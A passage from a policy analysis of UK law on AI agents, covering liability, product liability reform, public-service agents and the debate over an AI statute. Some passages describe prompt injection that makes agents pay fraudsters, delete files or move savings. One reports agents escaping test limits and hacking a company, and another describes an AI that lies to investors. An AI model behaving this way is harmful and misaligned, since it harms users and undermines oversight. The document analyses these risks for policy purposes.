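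Courts can also relax the usual test of causation. If both the missing program and a bad model update played a part, a judge might ask whether each materially contributed to the injury. A more generous rule comes from *Fairchild* (2002), in which workers had breathed asbestos at several jobs and couldn't prove which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords let them claim against employers who had materially increased the risk. Courts have applied that rule narrowly, so it may not help the husband.

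If the jar clearly listed peanuts and he didn't look, a judge could reduce his damages for contributory negligence. A reduction of a quarter would leave him with £6,000. The UKJT notes that contributory negligence never defeats a claim entirely.

The customer would find it much harder to recover her £400 by suing for negligence. The law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility for protecting the claimant from it, for example by giving advice the claimant relied on. The start-up may have done so, but a model developer that never dealt with her almost certainly hasn't. This limit doesn't apply to her husband's lost pay, because it follows from a physical injury.

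### Why software isn't like an employee

If a human shopper employed by the start-up had carelessly bought the sauce, the husband wouldn't need to show that the company's managers were at fault, because an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. But vicarious liability requires another person who has committed a wrong, and software isn't a legal person. So when the agent makes the same mistake, the husband has to show that people at the start-up designed, tested or supervised it carelessly.

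Employers remain vicariously liable for staff who use AI carelessly. A few organisations also have duties they can't pass to anyone else. An NHS trust, for example, can't avoid liability to a patient by blaming the company that made a faulty AI tool. Courts impose such duties only in particular relationships, and are unlikely to impose one for buying someone's groceries.

The law of agency doesn't fit AI agents either, despite the name. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, and can make contracts on the principal's behalf. The agent owes the principal loyalty, and others can sue an agent who claims authority they don't have. The household agent can't legally agree to anything, owe a duty or pay damages. The UKJT's statement doesn't cover contract formation, so it doesn't settle when an AI agent's purchase binds its user.

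A company can still be liable for what its software tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal awarded damages to an Air Canada passenger because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The UKJT takes a similar view of English law where a company has presented a chatbot as speaking for it. If the household agent told the customer that her tariff would cost £1,200 a year, she could therefore have a claim for negligent misrepresentation as well as breach of contract.

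### Should an agent be a legal person?

The Law Commission's 2025 paper uses the term "liability gap" for harm that no person or company is liable for. One of its examples is an AI system that sends false statements to investors because it has learned that lies bring in more money. The relevant crime requires knowledge or recklessness, so if nobody at the company read the messages or knew the system might lie, prosecutors might be unable to convict anyone.

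The Commission doesn't assume that every liability gap needs filling, since people and companies also cause harm without being liable for it, for instance when they have taken reasonable care. It made no proposals for reform but discussed one radical option, giving some AI systems legal personality. Companies already have this status, and other countries have extended it to Hindu temples and a river in New Zealand.

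The best argument for giving agents legal personality is that it could give the victim one clear defendant. If every company in the chain took reasonable care and the agent still ordered peanuts, the husband would recover nothing under present law. If the agent had legal personality, he could sue it without having to work out whether the start-up, the model's developer or a data supplier was at fault. The law could require each agent to have money or insurance before it started work. Developers might also be more willing to innovate if they didn't have to risk their own assets.

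That last advantage is also the main objection to making agents legal persons. Suppose the start-up made each household agent a separate legal person with £100 in its account. The husband would win his £8,000 claim but could collect only £100, while the start-up kept its subscription income. The start-up would also have less reason to pay for the program that checks ingredients. The Law Commission calls this kind of arrangement a "liability shield", and notes that letting AI systems hold assets would be complicated.

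Compulsory insurance would compensate victims when an agent has no money of its own, but it doesn't require making the agent a legal person. Parliament has already taken this approach with self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer generally pays people hurt in an accident that an insured vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar rule for agents would give the husband a single defendant without shielding the start-up from liability. The case for legal personality is therefore weak, at least while the companies that own and run agents can pay for the harm they cause.

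### What would change if software were a product

Product liability can also help people who can't prove carelessness. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was at fault. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are generally entitled to expect.

The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, which probably excludes downloaded software. The husband couldn't use it against the sauce's maker either, because the jar was correctly labelled and had nothing wrong with it. But if the household agent came built into a fridge, he might have a claim against the fridge's manufacturer for the same mistake.

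On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation on proposals that would remove this difference. In *Product liability*, the Commission provisionally proposes that "product" should include software and AI systems, however people receive them. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to change the law for the proposals to take effect.

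The present Act applies to manufacturers (including component makers), importers, and companies that put their own brand on a product. Other suppliers can be liable if they don't identify who supplied them. The Commission would add online marketplaces, companies that store and dispatch goods, and authorised representatives in the UK. Under the proposals, the start-up would be the obvious defendant for the household agent, and the model's developer might be liable for a defective component. If the developer is abroad, an authorised representative could be especially useful to a claimant.

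Deciding what counts as a defect would still be difficult. People don't expect a grocery agent to be perfect, but they might reasonably expect it never to ignore a recorded allergy. The Commission proposes a clearer framework for deciding this. In cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, a court could also presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. The husband might need this presumption if the agent's logs had disappeared. If the logs showed that the agent had a record of the allergy and ordered peanuts anyway, he could probably prove the defect without it.

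Updates cause another problem, because courts judge a product by its condition when the producer supplied it. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) warned that people might have no claim for defects that emerge later. For example, an agent could be safe when the customer signs up but start ignoring allergies after an update. The new proposals would clarify who is liable after a substantial modification. A substantial modification by the producer would also restart the long-stop, the period after which nobody can claim even if the damage has only just appeared. The long-stop is normally ten years, and the Commission would extend it to 25 years for harm that stays hidden.

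Producers would keep their existing defences, with some updates for digital products. One of these defences excuses a producer if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. In 2001 the High Court rejected that defence for blood infected with hepatitis C, because doctors knew of the risk even though they couldn't detect the virus in individual bags. The same reasoning could defeat an AI developer who argued that nobody could have predicted a particular mistake, because developers know that language models sometimes make mistakes.

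The Act already covers personal injury and some damage to private property. The Commission would add compensation for destroyed or corrupted data and for damage to property that people use for both work and private life, and create a new framework for psychiatric harm. Its main proposals don't cover purely financial loss, so the customer would still have to rely on her contract to recover £400.

Businesses may object to paying even when they have been careful. For injuries, the cost could be modest. If the agent caused one allergic reaction a year for every 100,000 customers, at £8,000 each, the start-up would pay £32,000 a year across its 400,000 customers, or 8p per customer. An insurer could easily cover that. A faulty update that affected every household with an allergy would cost far more, but the company able to release the update should also be responsible for testing it.

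Northern Ireland is due to adopt stricter rules sooner. CMS's *Product Liability reform* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for Northern Ireland to implement the EU's new product liability directive, which applies to software. A customer in Belfast might therefore be able to bring a product liability claim that a customer in Birmingham could not.

### Who pays after a cyber attack?

Victims can sue a criminal who hijacks the household agent, but they can rarely find him. The UKJT thinks a company is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of its AI unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The start-up could be liable on the second ground if it had let its email reader make payments freely despite the NCSC's warnings about prompt injection. The model's developer would be harder to sue, because the UKJT thinks liability for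 a general-purpose model would require more extreme circumstances. If the attack exposed personal data and the start-up had broken data protection law, customers could also claim compensation under the UK GDPR, including for distress.

The government may make such claims easier. In the Budget of 28 October 2026, it promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, describes this as the first formal pledge by a British government to examine the question. The promise is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and ministers haven't said which department will lead the work, or whether they want to let victims sue, impose new duties on software companies, or both.

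The consultation will build on the Law Commission's review, but the two only partly overlap. If hidden text in an email made the agent delete a customer's files, the Commission's proposal on destroyed data could help her. If the text made the agent pay £280 to a fake plumber, her loss would be purely financial, and her best chance of getting the money back would still be her contract with the start-up or a refund from her bank.

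## Running agents in public services

The law requires more of a public body that uses an agent than of a start-up that sells one, particularly if the agent makes decisions. This is because people can choose not to buy a household agent, but a jobseeker can't take her benefit claim to another department. By early December 2026 the government had launched a chatbot nationally and piloted a careers agent, but it doesn't seem to have launched an agent that acts for the general public.

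### What the government has built

GOV.UK Chat answers questions in the government's app, using guidance published on GOV.UK. It can explain how to apply for free childcare, but it can't make the application. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people used it in the weeks between its quiet release on 26 March and its official launch on 14 May.

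In *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, published in August 2025, the government announced plans for agents that could fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. If someone moved house, for example, an agent might update their driving licence, find them a new GP and register them to vote. The government asked frontier AI laboratories to help build a prototype, starting with careers, and said a national service might follow from late 2027.

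The UK government announced in January 2026 that it had chosen Anthropic as its partner (*Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*). Anthropic describes an agent, built on its Claude models, that advises jobseekers, helps them find training and remembers earlier conversations. People can control what it remembers or opt out. Anthropic's engineers work alongside the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, so that the government can maintain the system itself.

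The January announcement said a pilot was expected to begin later in the year. But on 16 March a minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that the pilot would be "concluding soon", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The Government Digital Service's public roadmap, *GOV.UK app*, says the first pilot explored how an assistant could help people aged 16 to 24 choose a career and take the next step.

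| Project | What it does | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Answers questions | In the app since March |
| "Agentic answers" in GOV.UK Chat | Would work through several steps to give a better answer | Planned for March 2027 |
| Careers assistant | Guides people aged 16 to 24 towards work or training | Piloted, with no results apparently published |
| Experimental agentic chat | Chooses from actions that GDS gives it | Described by GDS as an early experiment |
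| Liverpool City Region tools | Would help advisers support young people | Work starts in January 2027 |

The planned "agentic answers" would use an agent's loop, but only to answer questions. The experimental chat could also take actions. Kowalczyk's *Actions, skills and modes* lists possible ones, including checking a car's MOT status and registering its new owner. Unlike a wrong answer about an MOT, a mistaken registration would change an official record.

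The Liverpool project is for advisers as well as jobseekers. In *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026), the Cabinet Office promises that trained professionals will always make the decisions about a young person's support. The document doesn't describe the tools as agents.

### What the pilots measured

The best published evaluation is of GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions, so it doesn't show how well government software can take actions. The Government Digital Service (GDS) describes two pilots in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and GDS also ran timed tasks, diaries and surveys.

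The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Many of the answers GDS marked as inaccurate dealt with only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope, so if the 90% accuracy rate applied to the same questions, about 79% of them would have received an accurate answer.

That may be good enough for a chatbot that links to its sources, but an agent needs to be more reliable. An agent that enters ten facts on a form, with an independent 90% chance of getting each right, would complete only 35% of forms without a mistake. Even with a 99% chance per fact, about one form in ten would contain an error.

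GDS also reported that 73% of app users found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. Those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses GDS lists for the app study, so the true figures could easily be ten points higher or lower. All 508 attempts to jailbreak Chat failed. This is encouraging, but the attempts were made by members of the public, and by December 2025 AISI's experts had broken the safeguards of every system they had tested.

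There is much less evidence about the careers agent. In *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys*, Rodger describes a GDS prototype that asks young people about their goals and writes them a step-by-step plan. She reports "very positive" first signals from people aged 16 to 24 and quotes one satisfied participant, but doesn't say how many people took part or whether anyone found work. Murray said the final report on the pilot would consider accuracy and value. To measure value, GDS would need to follow up the people who used the agent and compare them with similar jobseekers who didn't.

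### Helping with a claim or deciding it

Suppose a jobseeker applies for universal credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. She has £2,400 in a current account and £7,600 in savings. An agent counts the savings account twice and calculates a total of £17,600, which is above the £16,000 limit for the benefit.

If the agent only helps a claimant fill in the form, she can correct a wrong figure before she submits it. If the agent decides the claim, the same error could lead it to refuse her, and she may have no income while she challenges the decision. The department would have to do much more before it used an agent to decide claims.

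A department's legal authority to run a benefit normally covers helping people with its forms. If its agent collects their details from other public bodies, the department also needs a lawful way to share the data, such as the powers in the Digital Economy Act 2017. If the agent decides claims, the department needs authority for software to make the decision. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make many benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. "Computer" is broad enough to include an AI agent, though a court might ask how an official can be responsible for a system whose decisions she can't explain.

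Other departments can't assume they have a similar power. Some taxpayers argued that automated tax notices were invalid because no tax officer had issued them, and in 2020 Parliament passed a law confirming that HMRC could use computers to issue such notices.

When Parliament gives a power to a minister, officials can usually exercise it on the minister's behalf under a principle from the *Carltona* case of 1943. The courts accepted this because officials work under the minister, who answers to Parliament for them. Neither software nor a supplier is an official, so a department that let a supplier's model set the criteria for a decision could face a claim that it had unlawfully delegated its power.

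A department must also keep an open mind where the law gives it discretion. Before it cuts a claimant's benefit for missing an appointment, for example, it has to consider whether the claimant had a good reason. An agent could remind claimants to attach a doctor's note without causing a problem, but if it rejected every explanation that lacked one, it would be applying a rigid rule that Parliament never made.

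**Meeting the equality duty.** Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty covers their use of both agents. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's wish to protect its trade secrets didn't excuse the force. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

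The department should therefore test its agent with different groups before launch. If the form agent made mistakes for 3% of fluent English speakers and 9% of other claimants, an overall error rate of 4% would hide the problem. The department would also need to keep testing, because a new model could change these figures.

**Publishing a record.** Central government departments must publish details of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The requirement covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them, so both agents would normally need a record. The wider public sector, including councils, is only encouraged to publish, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*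 cites a December 2024 policy that sets out the scope and exemptions.

This is government policy rather than a statutory duty. The jobseeker can learn from a record that the department uses an agent and roughly how it works, but not why the agent refused her claim. For that she needs the reasons for the decision in her case.

**Providing a route to a person.** The claimant should be able to finish the form by phone or with help at a jobcentre. If the agent refuses her claim, she can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal. Data protection law also gives her safeguards against automated decisions. The official who reconsiders the claim needs to see her bank statements, because the agent's summary would only repeat the £17,600.

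The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for public bodies, including meaningful human control at the right stages and working with procurement staff early. In November the Department for Work and Pensions told an MP that it follows the government's AI procurement guidelines and checks suppliers' security evidence throughout a contract (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). It did not say what it had discussed with GDS, the Government Cyber Unit and the NCSC, which the MP had asked.

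### When citizens bring their own agents

People could use the household agent to fill in their universal credit form without waiting for a government agent. The department might not know that software was involved.

On 17 November 2026, the day after the regulators published their joint letter on personal AI agents, Loosemore criticised the government because, to his knowledge, "no-one senior has taken the lead and published a position" on them. He wants the government to set its own rules, because public services are universal and their decisions can have profound consequences. He argues that if it waits, large technology companies will shape the rules in their own interests.

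No department seems to have replied publicly to Loosemore's criticism by early December. The government's published plans partly support it. The August 2025 announcement mentioned that private companies' agents could book flights and restaurants, but for public services it discussed only a government-built agent. Loosemore is a partner at Public Digital, a consultancy that advises organisations on digital change, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He accepts that plenty of people inside government understand the problem.

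In his *Know Your Agent* briefing, Loosemore suggests three checks before a service acts on an agent's request. The service would verify the digital signature of the company that runs the agent, check that the citizen's permission covers this exact action and hasn't expired, and apply its own limits. It would then send the citizen a receipt so she could challenge or stop the agent's action.

The permission might let the household agent prepare one universal credit claim, using information from two named bank accounts, until 31 January. The department would ask the customer herself to confirm her savings before accepting the claim.

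Public services already deal with human representatives. HMRC lets taxpayers authorise an accountant, for example, but HMRC can identify an accountant and hold them responsible. Permission can also involve several people. Downs reports in *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems* that GDS interviewed carers, advisers and charity workers about acting for others, and concluded that agents need to support parents, carers and other trusted helpers. If a woman who cares for her father used an agent to claim his benefits, the department would have to check that he had authorised her and that she had authorised the agent.

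These checks fail if the agent works unannounced in the citizen's own browser, because the department sees only a correct login. Loosemore therefore recommends fresh confirmation before important actions, whoever appears to be making them. An agent in the browser could press an on-screen button itself, so the department should send the request to the citizen's phone or another separate channel, though using the phone won't work if the agent controls that too.

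Suppose the household agent can see only the current account and declares savings of £2,400 instead of £10,000. Universal credit normally falls by £4.35 a month for every £250 of savings, or part of £250, above £6,000. The department would overpay the customer by £69.60 a month, or £835.20 over a year. It can recover the money from her even if she knew nothing about the mistake, and may add a £50 penalty if she was negligent. It is unclear whether trusting an agent with the form counts as negligence. She might recover some of her loss from the start-up, but she couldn't delay repaying the department until that claim was settled.

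### A flood of applications

Private agents could also increase the number of claims and appeals. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Loosemore describes asking an agent whether his council tax band was fair. It found that his band was higher than his neighbours' and offered to continue. He stopped it there but thought it could have gathered property data, written an appeal and submitted it for about 12p.

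He argues that many services stay affordable because slow, confusing procedures put off people who are entitled to use them. He also cites a rise of more than 60% in benefit appeals since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022. The timing doesn't prove AI caused the rise, since appeals also depend on how many claims the department decides and how many it refuses. In a stronger example from his briefing, objections to property tax valuations in a Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. In August he still found no evidence that agents acting alone were flooding services.

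Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) warn in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that measures against a surge in demand could make access less fair. For instance, requiring every applicant to telephone would exclude some disabled people, while a well-designed agent could still make the call. Clearer rules and simpler forms would help more, because they reduce work for both officials and applicants.

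### How quickly should the government move?

The case for moving faster is that the present system already fails many people. The Cabinet Office says nearly a million young people are out of work, education and training, and Rodger describes a 17-year-old who has to piece together advice from several departments. An agent could save young people time and find support they didn't know about. If the government doesn't offer one, people will use private agents, which may cost money and be built around a company's interests.

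The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that the public sector relied on a small number of large technology companies, and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with this. GOV.UK Chat and the careers agent both use Anthropic's models, which GOV.UK Chat accesses through Amazon's Bedrock platform. The government also needs Anthropic's voluntary cooperation for AISI's tests, which could make it harder for the government to make demands as a customer.

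GDS says it tested several models, including open-source ones, and chose based on accuracy and speed. It designed Chat to allow upgrades to new models. The government said in 2025 that it would keep ownership of the agent it was commissioning, but this doesn't mean it would own the underlying model. To have a real choice of supplier, GDS would need to maintain its own tests and run them regularly on a second company's model.

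Redress is a more immediate problem. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that gaps between regulators would leave some people harmed by AI without a remedy. A benefit claimant can appeal against a refusal. But if a government careers agent wrongly told a young person she didn't qualify for an apprenticeship, there might be no formal decision to appeal against, and she might never discover the mistake.

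GDS could reduce that risk by saving each recommendation with its source, and by letting a careers adviser correct it and contact others who received the same advice. With those safeguards, offering agents that prepare forms would be reasonable well before 2028. Agents that refuse claims should not be introduced until their error rates are published, broken down by group, and there are enough officials to reconsider refusals quickly.

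## Judging whether agents need a dedicated statute

People harmed by an agent in Britain rely on laws that Parliament mostly wrote for other purposes. Two parliamentary committees concluded this autumn that those laws are not enough, but ministers disagree for now. Both the government and its main critics would keep data protection and consumer law, and both want an international agreement. They differ over what Britain should do by itself, especially whether it should regulate the companies that develop frontier models.

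### The government's case

Ministers would let regulators that already know their fields oversee how AI is used. An FCA supervisor, for example, understands how an unaffordable loan harms a borrower and can act under existing rules without waiting for Parliament to define AI. Where ministers see a particular danger, they prefer to add a targeted power to another law, as with the cyber security bill.

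Frontier developers are harder to regulate because most of them are in the United States and China. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds argued on 6 December that no country could pass such a law alone. He thought legally requiring independent tests before models are released would be counter-productive, because Britain might lose access to them. Britain could then also lose the technology it needs to deal with the security risks, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026).

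Andy Burnham wants an international agreement first. He hopes that the G20, which includes both the United States and China, will adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, during Britain's presidency. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, openness and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation of risks, and the development of beneficial uses. Britain lacks direct power over the developers, but such an agreement could bind governments that have it.

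But the compact is nearly a year away. Even at the eight-month doubling rate that AISI estimated in 2025, the length of cyber tasks models can complete would almost triple by then. Burnham accepted that governments might need safeguards before the summit, and that the cyber security bill does not fully address AI. He has set up and will chair a Cabinet committee on AI, but has given no timetable for an AI bill.

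### A bill and a regulator to protect human rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights starts with the people AI affects, such as an employee whom software flags for disciplinary action. She may never learn that AI was involved, and so may have no reason to complain. Even if she finds out, she may not know which of several regulators to approach, and no single body coordinates them.

The committee's report of 14 September makes 20 formal recommendations. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, sets out the AI Bill they describe. It would put broad principles in statute and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update. The main requirements would be:

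- stricter duties for systems and models that pose higher risks
- approval before anyone supplies or deploys a system with a high risk of harming human rights
- due diligence by every company in the supply chain of a high-risk system, including the model's developer
- disclosure and a full explanation when AI significantly affects people
- bans on the most dangerous uses, such as subliminal techniques and inferring people's emotions

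The Bill would also implement the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain has signed but not ratified. An independent regulator would enforce the rules and could take systems off the market. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), committee chair Alex Sobel calls for a single AI regulator that would set policy, monitor performance and have real enforcement powers.

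Risk tiers would be difficult to apply to agents. The committee gives shopping as an example of a low-risk use, so the household agent might be subject to light legal duties when it buys groceries. But it also reads email and makes payments, so Parliament would have to decide whether the riskiest function determines the tier for the whole product.

A bigger problem is that the proposed bans, if defined strictly, could outlaw frontier models that British companies use today. The bans would extend to very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control, and some agents have already got round their testers' limits. The committee wants a public consultation on the precise list of banned systems.

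The government's reply was due on 14 November. According to Business Quarter, the government published it on 20 November and emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, complained that no reply had appeared, perhaps because the signatories wrote the letter before the reply came out. The government had still not agreed to introduce an AI bill.

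### Ten gaps and a power to stop

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes an economic argument for regulation. It cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but thinks people and businesses won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it. In its report of 18 November, the committee identifies ten gaps in the framework for AI safety.

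Five of them concern what happens before a model goes on sale. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, and AISI has no statutory right to test a model. Developers don't have to provide evidence that a model is safe or let an independent party verify their claims. There are also too few controls on how they train, contain and internally use models.

The other five gaps mainly concern what happens when something goes wrong. Developers have no general duty to report AI incidents, and the authorities have no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Victims' routes to compensation are inadequate, and whistleblowers need better protection. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

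To fill these gaps, the committee thinks Britain may need targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. Burnham also wants an international agreement. The committee wants the government to explain how all five measures would fit together. The government doesn't seem to have replied by early December. Departments normally have two months, so a reply would be due in mid-January.

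The first gap may be the hardest to fill. Experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. Parliament could not wait for them to agree, but it could start with a law covering harms that few people would tolerate, such as an agent attacking a hospital's computers.

### Emergency powers

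Some peers want a narrower and faster measure. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the cyber security bill that would let the government shut down data centres and dangerous AI systems in a national security emergency. Kelly reports that he called the powers a "vital safety net". If an agent were attacking the electricity grid, officials would need legal authority to act immediately.

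Ministers have proposed a related power. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments from August that adapt the powers Britain used to restrict Huawei's equipment in its 5G networks. A senior minister could order companies in critical sectors, including energy, water, transport, health and data centres, to stop using a supplier's products or to disable equipment already installed. The minister would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. Secrecy may sometimes protect national security, but a supplier can't point out a mistake in an order it doesn't know about.

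### The case for clarity without new rules

Many companies would rather have better guidance than a new statute. Financial firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority that they saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, and firms that responded to the DRCF wanted clarity and common standards. Under a new statute, a company that already deals with the ICO, the FCA and the CMA would face a fourth regulator for the same product. Legal and paperwork costs would burden small companies most, while the largest developers could easily afford them.

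This case is persuasive for a company that deploys an agent, because existing law already covers most of what it does. But guidance can't give the company new legal rights. The start-up behind the household agent can't make its model supplier disclose test results or report a dangerous fault. A legal duty on developers to do so would cost the start-up very little and might help it considerably, so large developers and their customers may benefit from different rules.

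### Can regulators of uses reach a developer?

Regulators can reach a foreign developer that offers its own product to the British public. The CMA persuaded Meta to change its terms for Muse. After pressure from the ICO, ten large developers changed or promised to change how they handle personal data.

Regulators have less power over a developer that only supplies its model to other companies. If a model update makes a start-up's agent pay the wrong bills, the FCA can question the start-up, but it has no comparable power over the supplier unless the Treasury has designated the supplier as critical to the financial system. The ICO can investigate how the supplier handles personal data, but data protection law doesn't limit a model's ability to hack.

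Some dangers also arise before an agent is put to any use that could be regulated. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

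The CMA and the FCA would have had little to investigate, since the agents were not serving a customer. Hacking is a crime in Britain, but prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended it. The business committee is therefore right that regulating how AI is used leaves a gap. But it would be hard for a British statute to control a test inside an American company, although it could require any developer that sells in Britain to report such an incident.

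### Is voluntary access enough for AISI?

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Claude Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI.

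*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI got its access back after 17 days. AISI could presumably have used the public versions in the meantime, like any customer. But the safeguards on a public version can hide the model's capabilities, and once a model is on sale, it is too late to fix a fault before customers encounter it.

A legal right to early access might not have prevented this. The companies would have had to choose between a British law and a request from their own government in Washington, and they would probably have followed the request. Parliament could ban the sale of a model until AISI had tested it, but in September such a ban might have kept three new models off the British market for weeks. Officials also fear that AISI would lose the cooperation it has now if a new regulator were created.

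The voluntary system is still fragile because a developer can withdraw at any time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. It could, for example, develop ways to identify agents and trace their actions, and set requirements for British companies that evaluate AI. AISI would then be useful even when a laboratory refused to cooperate. But the evaluation companies would also need access to the models, so someone would still have to persuade or compel developers to provide it.

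A right to test models already on sale in Britain, with their safeguards switched off, would be easier to defend because it would not delay releases, although the tests would come too late to prevent a bad one.

### Would a British law delay new models?

The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. GovAI identified models that were released later in the EU or the UK than in the United States, or never released there, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

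The study's figures of 11% for the EU and 7% for the UK amount to about 41 delayed or withheld releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider the risk of delays when designing AI rules.

These figures show that regulation can slow a release and that data protection law already influences developers. They give much less support to Reynolds's fear of losing access to frontier models. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a broad index of capabilities. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could build on it from the start. Delays also became less common over time, and GovAI found none affecting publicly released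 models in the first five months of 2026.

Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more model delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If that is right, a British AI law with clear guidance might delay fewer models than a vague law that companies had to interpret for themselves.

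The study can't be used to predict what an AI statute would do. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and weren't yet enforceable. The reasons for each delay are also uncertain, since the study relied on public sources and a company may blame a regulator rather than admit that its product wasn't ready. Some of the problem comes from Meta, which delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in Britain.

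Reynolds is right that Britain depends on foreign developers, but it could lose access to their models even if it passes no AI law. American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and a restricted version of Mythos. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to access than regulation.

### Money, skills and enforcement

Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February. Computer Weekly reported that regulators described a lack of resources as their main hurdle. Giving them more powers would achieve little if they couldn't afford to hire people who understand agents.

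AISI has more of the necessary skills, but its budget is only £80 million a year. According to Business Quarter, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, compared this with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year. Much of that money presumably pays for chips and data centres, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in expertise. Metreweli also wants developers to give independent researchers access to models before release. A day later, Reynolds refused to make this kind of testing compulsory.

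The regulators have taken little enforcement action over agents, and none of the CMA's listed consumer investigations is about an agent's own conduct. Cases against foreign companies can also be slow. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million for collecting images of people in Britain from the internet. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, and in October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that UK data protection law did apply and sent the case back.

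A new regulator would not solve these problems quickly, because it would need the same scarce specialists as AISI and the ICO, and time to write its codes. Ofcom already existed when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but the first main duties on illegal content did not take effect until March 2025. A new body would probably take longer. Giving an existing regulator AISI's expertise and a few new powers would be faster, but would not provide the single point of contact that the human rights committee wants.

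### Who could stop a dangerous agent?

Suppose two million British users have connected an American company's agent to their savings, email and shopping accounts. After an update on a Friday evening, the agent starts following hidden instructions on shop websites. Each day it harms 20,000 people by moving their savings, forwarding their private emails and ordering things they don't want.

The developer could withdraw the update within an hour, and would probably want to. The authorities' powers matter if the developer denies the fault or delays the withdrawal.

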